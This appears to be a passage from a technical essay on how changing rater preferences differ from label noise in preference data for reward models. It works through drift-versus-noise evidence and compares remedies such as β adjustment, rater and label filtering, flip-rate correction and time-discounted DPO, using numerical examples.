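The study by Keswani and colleagues comes close to the design needed to test for drift in preference data. Participants compared hypothetical kidney patients who differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 with at least three valid sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and consecutive sessions were about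 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent on the two comparisons where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

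The researchers also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers from each session. They used each pair of models to predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Finally, they split people at the median on how stable their answers were and how stable their models were. That left 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were stable on only one. A Bradley-Terry neural network trained on part of a person's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 0.16 higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. For a language model trained on everybody's answers together, the difference was 0.05.

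#### How much of this is change?

The changed answers could all be noise. A person with fixed preferences and a 15% error rate would depart from her usual answer about 15% of the time. The measure also understates noise, because it counts whichever answer a person gave more often as her usual one. Someone who guessed on all six presentations across three sessions would appear to depart from her usual answer only 34% of the time.

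Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it was greater for comparisons that people found harder. But they measured difficulty by how close the two patients' fitted scores were. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more mistakes when those scores are close, so noise of this kind would produce the same association.

The differences between session models are also hard to interpret, because each model estimates the weights of eight features from only 60 answers. If the differences in a feature are scaled to have a variance of 1, the standard error of its weight is at least 0.26. A person whose true weight is always 0.5 could easily have an estimated weight of 0.25 in one session and 0.75 in the next. Noisier answers make the estimates less precise, so people who make more mistakes will seem to change their decision rule more. This may explain much of the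 strong correlation (0.65) between the stability of people's answers and the stability of their models.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since it should be the same however far apart the sessions were. The decline is better evidence that preferences changed, as is the finding that predictions for the least stable group usually got worse with time. But a correlation of −0.12 is weak. How carefully people answered may also have changed over the sessions, which would make the models differ even if what people valued stayed the same.

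The study didn't estimate β, so it can't show whether the weights changed together, as they would if people became more or less careful, or separately. One of its measures, how evenly each person's decisions drew on the eight features, comes close to distinguishing the two. It uses only the relative importance of each feature, so multiplying every true weight by the same number would leave the correct value unchanged. In the most stable group, decisions came to depend on fewer features over the sessions. This suggests a real change in the decision rule, but a person who only became more careful would also seem to rely on fewer features, because with only 60 answers, mistakes make irrelevant features look important.

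The unstable group's higher prediction error is partly a result of how the researchers selected the group. They chose raters who gave inconsistent answers, which are harder to predict whatever the cause. A team that discarded such raters as unreliable could be removing people who had changed their minds, people who made many mistakes, or both.

Asking people to explain their choices helps somewhat, but their explanations don't always match what they chose. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with the most stable answers, these ratings differed most from the importance implied by their choices. People in these groups relied on few features but said that more of them mattered. Keswani and colleagues still recommend collecting reasons as well as choices, because choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why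 someone changed.

The data could still support a sharper test than the ones reported. The stability measure combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, but the study recorded both, so they could be compared. With 404 people, six comparisons and at least three sessions, there should be about 7,000 or more pairs of answers to the same question in the same session. If a 15% error rate explained all the disagreement, two answers would differ about 26% of the time, whether they came from the same session or from sessions a week apart. If people had changed their minds between sessions, answers from different sessions would differ more often than answers from the same session.

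## What happens when drift is treated with remedies for noise

Most remedies for noisy labels give less weight to labels that look unreliable, usually because they disagree with the rest of the data. But soon after people change their minds, the labels that disagree are the ones that show what they now want, so several of these remedies do worse than pooling all labels with equal weight.

Many teams can't check whether they have drift or noise. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or timing information that would show whether raters stay consistent.

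To compare the remedies on one case, suppose the goldfish rater turns against neat rhymes three quarters of the way through the project instead of halfway. Comparison B, between the neat and the loose poem, has 400 labels. Her margin for the neat poem is 2 for the first 300 labels and −2 for the last 100 labels, so on average she answers as follows.

| | Chose the neat poem | Chose the loose poem |
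|---|---|---|
| First 300 labels | 264 | 36 |
| Last 100 labels | 12 | 88 |
| All 400 labels | 276 | 124 |

The neat poem wins 69% of all comparisons, which gives a pooled margin of 0.80 in its favour, although she now rejects it 88% of the time. Of the 124 votes for the loose poem, 36 are slips and 88 are sincere.

### Lowering β for every label

The best evidence for assuming a low β comes from simulations by Ghosal and colleagues. A robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to a goal in one corner and must learn how many points each of four colours is worth. Simulated people with a known β taught it by demonstrating routes, choosing between two routes, or stopping the robot partway along one. The researchers compared learners that used a β fitted in the calibration task, a default β of 1, or the true β. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot earns as many points as possible and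 1 means it does no better than moving at random.

The learner with the fitted β did about as well as the one with the true β. The default learner did much worse when people were less consistent than its β implied, but hardly any worse when they were more consistent. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise setting β too low rather than too high when no good estimate is available.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors. In one test, the simulated people neglected distant rewards and paid too much attention to intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases.

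This advice only partly carries over to language models. When the assumed β was too low, the inferred point values were further from the true ones, but the robot's regret stayed about the same because quite different point values can lead to the same best route. Such errors do affect a language model trained with a KL penalty, because its behaviour depends on the size of each reward difference relative to τ.

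A low β doesn't correct drift either. Take again the learner that considers only two possible rewards, one for each of the rater's tastes. Each vote shifts its log-odds by 2β, so after all 400 labels the log-odds in favour of the neat poem are

$$2\beta\,(276-124)=304\,\beta.$$

That is 304 if β is 1 and about 122 if β is 0.4. Even if β is 0.1, it is 30, so the learner is still practically certain of the outdated preference. Old and new labels count equally at any β, and no positive β changes the sign.

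Lowering β can backfire in a language model's reward model. Ghosal and colleagues required the four point values to form a vector of length 1, so the rewards couldn't grow to offset a lower β. Reward models for language usually have no such constraint. If the developers set β to 0.4 in the loss, the fit still has to match the 69%, so the reward difference rises from 0.8 to 2. Training on that reward with the same τ then pushes the policy harder towards the neat poem.

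### Setting β for each label

A separate β for each label can overturn a majority, because it doesn't treat all labels alike. Horter and colleagues calculate it from a language model's estimate $D$ of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice:

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k\,(\theta-D)\big).$$

β falls to one half when the estimate reaches the threshold θ, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. For the larger dataset, θ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30, which makes the formula close to an on/off switch. An estimate of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.05.

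The method was tested on questions designed to provoke known errors of reasoning, each with a correct answer and a biased one. In the main test, three of every four labels marked the biased answer as preferred. A reward model was trained on these labels, and a language model was then trained against it. The language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. When β was fixed at a single value, accuracy fell to about 1.7% and varied little for values between 0.1 and 1. This supports the point about uniform β, since lowering it for every label did not stop the model from learning the bias in the majority of labels.

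The benefit depended on how well the detector recognized each bias. For the 21 biases it recognized with over 85% accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points. For the four it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The detector also had to judge the chosen answer, not just the question. On the smaller dataset, a version that used only the question did no better than a fixed β.

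The detector receives the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the date or the rater's other choices, so it would give a vote for the neat poem the same β in March as in September. If neither poem looks like the product of a bias, the fit stays at the pooled estimate of about 0.80 for the neat poem.

The result is worse if the new preference resembles a bias. Suppose a rater compares advice to abandon a half-written novel with advice to finish it. At first she prefers the advice to abandon it by a margin of 2. Halfway through the project she comes to value finishing things for their own sake, and her margin becomes −2. A detector could easily mistake this for the sunk-cost fallacy, persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. If it scores each choice to finish at 0.6 and each choice to abandon at 0.2, their β values are about 0.002 and 0.998 respectively.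 Ordinary pooling would put the reward difference at zero. With these β values, the estimated difference is about 6.7 in favour of abandoning the novel, more than three times her original margin.

Horter and colleagues added random noise to the detector, lowering its accuracy from 83% to 57%, and found that the resulting values of β still did more good than harm. But misreading a new preference as a bias would be a systematic error, because the detector would repeat it on every label that expresses the preference.

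The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is reasonable for questions about probability, which have correct answers that the researchers also used to choose $k$ and θ. Nobody can tune the formula that way for a taste in poems or the value of finishing a novel.

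### Removing inconsistent raters

Some answers don't express a preference, which is the case for filtering them out. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers, they found someone who rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help. No plausible view about greetings explains these scores, and a reward model trained on them would learn from answers that express no preference.

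They also argue that such answers don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. In small samples of raters, removing the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract describes the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but in the analysis it is the gap between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by about half as much.

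These results show that filtering makes a difference, but they don't show that it helps. Ghafouri and colleagues say its effect on reward models is still an open question.

This analysis measures inconsistency as how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme, compared with a random baseline for that person. The prompts differ, so some of the variation may come from raters who distinguish carefully between mild and severe cases. The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the ratings, so someone who rates a theme near 70 for the first half of the project and near 30 for the second half has the same variance as someone who alternates between 70 and 30 throughout.

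They also propose measuring the share of repeated items that a rater answers the same way both times. A share near 50% would suggest that the rater has no real preference, and in their classification they recommend excluding or down-weighting such answers. But a rater with clear preferences can get the same score. Suppose the goldfish rater judges comparisons A and B once before her change of mind and once after it. In comparison A, where her preference for the on-topic poem is stable, her two answers agree 79% of the time. In comparison B, they agree 21% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as for someone who guesses.

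The classification treats stability over time as a mark of a genuine preference and has no category for a changed mind. But Ghafouri and colleagues also considered the content of the items when they examined 44 cases in which a rater gave conflicting scores to an identical item. They attributed 25 of these cases to the lack of a real preference, and all 25 involved generic exchanges or factual questions rather than opinions or values. A person reading the items would therefore keep many ratings that an automatic cutoff would remove even though they reflect a changed mind.

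Removing people who change their minds can also distort the result badly. Suppose 100 raters all prefer the neat poem in March, 60 of them have turned against it by September, and nobody makes mistakes. With equal numbers of labels from each month, the neat poem wins 70% of the pooled choices, although its current support is 40%. If the developers remove everyone whose answers changed, the remaining 40 raters all prefer it. The filtered data then show no disagreement, but they overstate current support by 60 percentage points, compared with 30 for the pooled data.

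### Removing or reversing suspicious labels

Developers can also filter individual labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five preference datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% in SHP, another human-labelled dataset. It flagged between 1% and 6% in the other three.

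A flagged label may still be correct. Pan and colleagues list fatigue, subjective bias, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes of such labels, but a label could also look wrong because the comparison was close, the raters disagreed or a rater's preference changed.

Pan and colleagues' own method filters labels during training. It uses optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the two sets are the labels in the data and the model's predictions. The mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. Ordinary optimal transport has to pair every label, including the wrong ones. Pan and colleagues pair only a fraction κ of the data, so the labels with the largest mismatch don't influence training. They set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise.

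To test this, they took the three datasets with few flagged labels and randomly flipped some of the training labels, so they knew which were wrong. In the main comparison, they flipped 20%. Filtering reduced the mean squared error of the predictions on one dataset to 0.063, from 0.083 with ordinary training. On all three datasets, it gave a lower error than any of the 15 other noise-handling methods they tried. Language models trained against the filtered reward model also gave somewhat safer answers. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

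This kind of filter would keep the wrong labels for the goldfish rater. Every label compares the same two poems and the loss ignores dates, so only agreement with the majority matters. If κ is 0.69, the filter keeps the 276 votes for the neat poem and removes all 124 votes for the loose poem, 71% of which express what she now wants. Of her last 100 labels, it keeps only the 12 slips. Reversing those 124 labels instead of removing them would produce 400 votes for the neat poem, which she has come to dislike.

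Pan and colleagues' method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels on similar texts more than wrong labels do. They warn that it may fail if the noise imitates a systematic pattern. A change in taste produces a systematic pattern even when the labels contain no noise.

### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Instead of looking for the wrong labels, developers can assume how many there are and adjust the loss. Son and colleagues cite a version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues that handles noisy labels whose flip rate is known. The standard way to build such a loss is short. Suppose each label has a chance ε, below one half, of being reversed. Write $\ell(a,b)$ for the ordinary loss when the label favours $a$ over $b$. The corrected loss is

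$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the original labels, because the terms from the reversed labels cancel. For a pair with many labels, it amounts to replacing the observed frequency $q$ with

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A complete reversal of preference fits this formula well. If the rater's margin changes from 2 to −2, her early labels are exactly like flipped labels relative to her current taste. If she changes her mind a quarter of the way through, the loose poem wins 69% of the time, and an ε of 0.25 corrects this to 88%, her true current preference.

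If she changes her mind three quarters of the way through, the neat poem wins 69% of the time, and the same ε corrects that to 88%, the full strength of her old preference. An ε of 0.75 would give the right answer, but the method requires the assumption that most labels are correct, because without it there would be no way to tell which answer to restore. If she changes her mind exactly halfway through, every permitted ε leaves the neat poem's win rate at 50%.

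Drift in one comparison can also spoil the correction for another. Suppose the developers estimate the flip rate by checking all the labels against the preferences they found early in the project. In comparison A nothing has changed, and in comparison B a quarter of the labels look flipped. With equal numbers of labels, the average flip rate is 12.5%. Applied to comparison A, where the goldfish poem wins 88.1% of the time, the correction gives

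$$\frac{0.881-0.125}{1-0.25}\approx 1.01.$$

No probability can exceed 1, so no finite reward difference minimizes the corrected loss. Training would keep raising the goldfish poem's reward until the developers stopped it, and under DPO the policy would keep moving away from the reference model.

Even when noise really has flipped labels, correcting for it can help little if developers have to estimate the flip rates. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a standard loss correction reduced the error only from 0.083 to 0.080, and they describe estimates of flip rates as brittle in reward modelling.

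### Discounting old labels

Son and colleagues designed their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), for changing preferences. They multiply each label's ordinary DPO loss $\ell_i$ by a weight that depends on its age:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i .$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of the label, $T$ is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In several of their experiments γ was 0.95, with labels spread over 100 time steps. The weight then halves about every 13.5 steps, and the oldest labels count for 0.6% as much as the newest.

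If the goldfish rater's 400 labels are spread over 100 steps, this weighting changes the fitted margin from 0.80 in favor of the neat poem to 0.72 in favor of the loose one. The sign is now right, but the margin is well short of 2 because labels from before the change still have about 27% of the total weight. A γ of 0.9 would raise the margin to 1.56.

#### Tests with simulated drift

In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues labeled comparisons with one reward model up to a certain step and with another after that. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on these labels and checked how often it ranked new pairs as the second reward model did. Standard DPO did badly when the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, since most labels then reflected the old preferences. NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. The two methods performed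 about equally when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when preferences did not change.

NS-DPO also did better under gradual drift. In one test, simulated preferences moved from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help standard DPO much, so giving a model the dates isn't enough if training still counts every label equally.

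These results have two limitations. In one group of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change. A switch at step 80, for example, gave a γ of about 0.77. In practice, a team would have to guess or estimate the date. Son and colleagues also measured only whether the model ranked pairs correctly, so the results don't show whether discounting restores the size of the margins.

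They prove a guarantee for a simpler class of policies, assuming a known limit on the total change in preferences. The expected loss of reward, compared with the best policy for current preferences, shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Chowdhury and colleagues obtained the same rate for random flips of known frequency. The usual rate with fixed preferences and no flips is $n^{-1/2}$. If the total drift stays the same, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

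#### What discounting costs when nothing has changed

Son and colleagues conclude that NS-DPO won't hurt performance if there is no drift. Their test supports this for a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, but discounting always loses some information. With γ at 0.95 over 100 steps, the discounted labels are as informative as about 39% of them would be with equal weights, so standard errors rise by 61%. With γ at 0.9, standard errors more than double.

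Discounting older labels matters most for close comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers one poem by a constant margin of 0.2 and gives 400 labels. A fit with equal weights ranks the poems in the wrong order about 2% of the time, and a fit with a γ of 0.95 does so about 11% of the time. Comparison A loses the same accuracy even if there is drift elsewhere, because the discount also applies to topics on which preferences haven't changed. The problem is worse if the developers collected most labels on a topic early. Old safety labels, for instance, could lose nearly all their influence even though they are still correct.

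Discounting older answers makes the estimate worse if raters get less careful over time. Suppose a rater's margin falls from 3 to 1 halfway through because she is tired. Pooling all her answers gives a margin of 1.67. Discounting with a γ of 0.95 gives 1.08, which is further from her true margin of 3, because her tired answers now make up 93% of the total weight. If her preference had weakened from 3 to 1, 1.08 would be close to the right answer.

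The choice of remedy therefore depends on why the labels disagree. Researchers can narrow down the cause by repeating comparisons, as Keswani and colleagues did, and by checking records of when each rater worked and under which instructions.

| Why the labels disagree | Remedy that fits | What another remedy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips at a steady rate | Fit β, or correct for a measured flip rate | Discounting old labels would waste information |
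| Known reasoning errors on questions with correct answers | Set β for each label | A single low β would leave the majority's error in place |
| Raters have no opinion on the question | Remove or down-weight answers that repeats within a session show to be guesses | Discounting would keep the newest guesses |
| Raters get tired as the project goes on | Use a lower β for the later labels | Discounting would favour the tired answers |
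| Most raters' preferences have changed | Discount old labels, or refit to recent ones | Filtering soon after the change would remove the new preference |
| Raters changed in different directions or at different times | Model each rater's preferences over time | Removing inconsistent raters would keep only those who never changed |
| New instructions or new raters arrived on a known date | Fit the labels from before and after that date separately | A flip-rate correction would favour whichever period supplied more labels |
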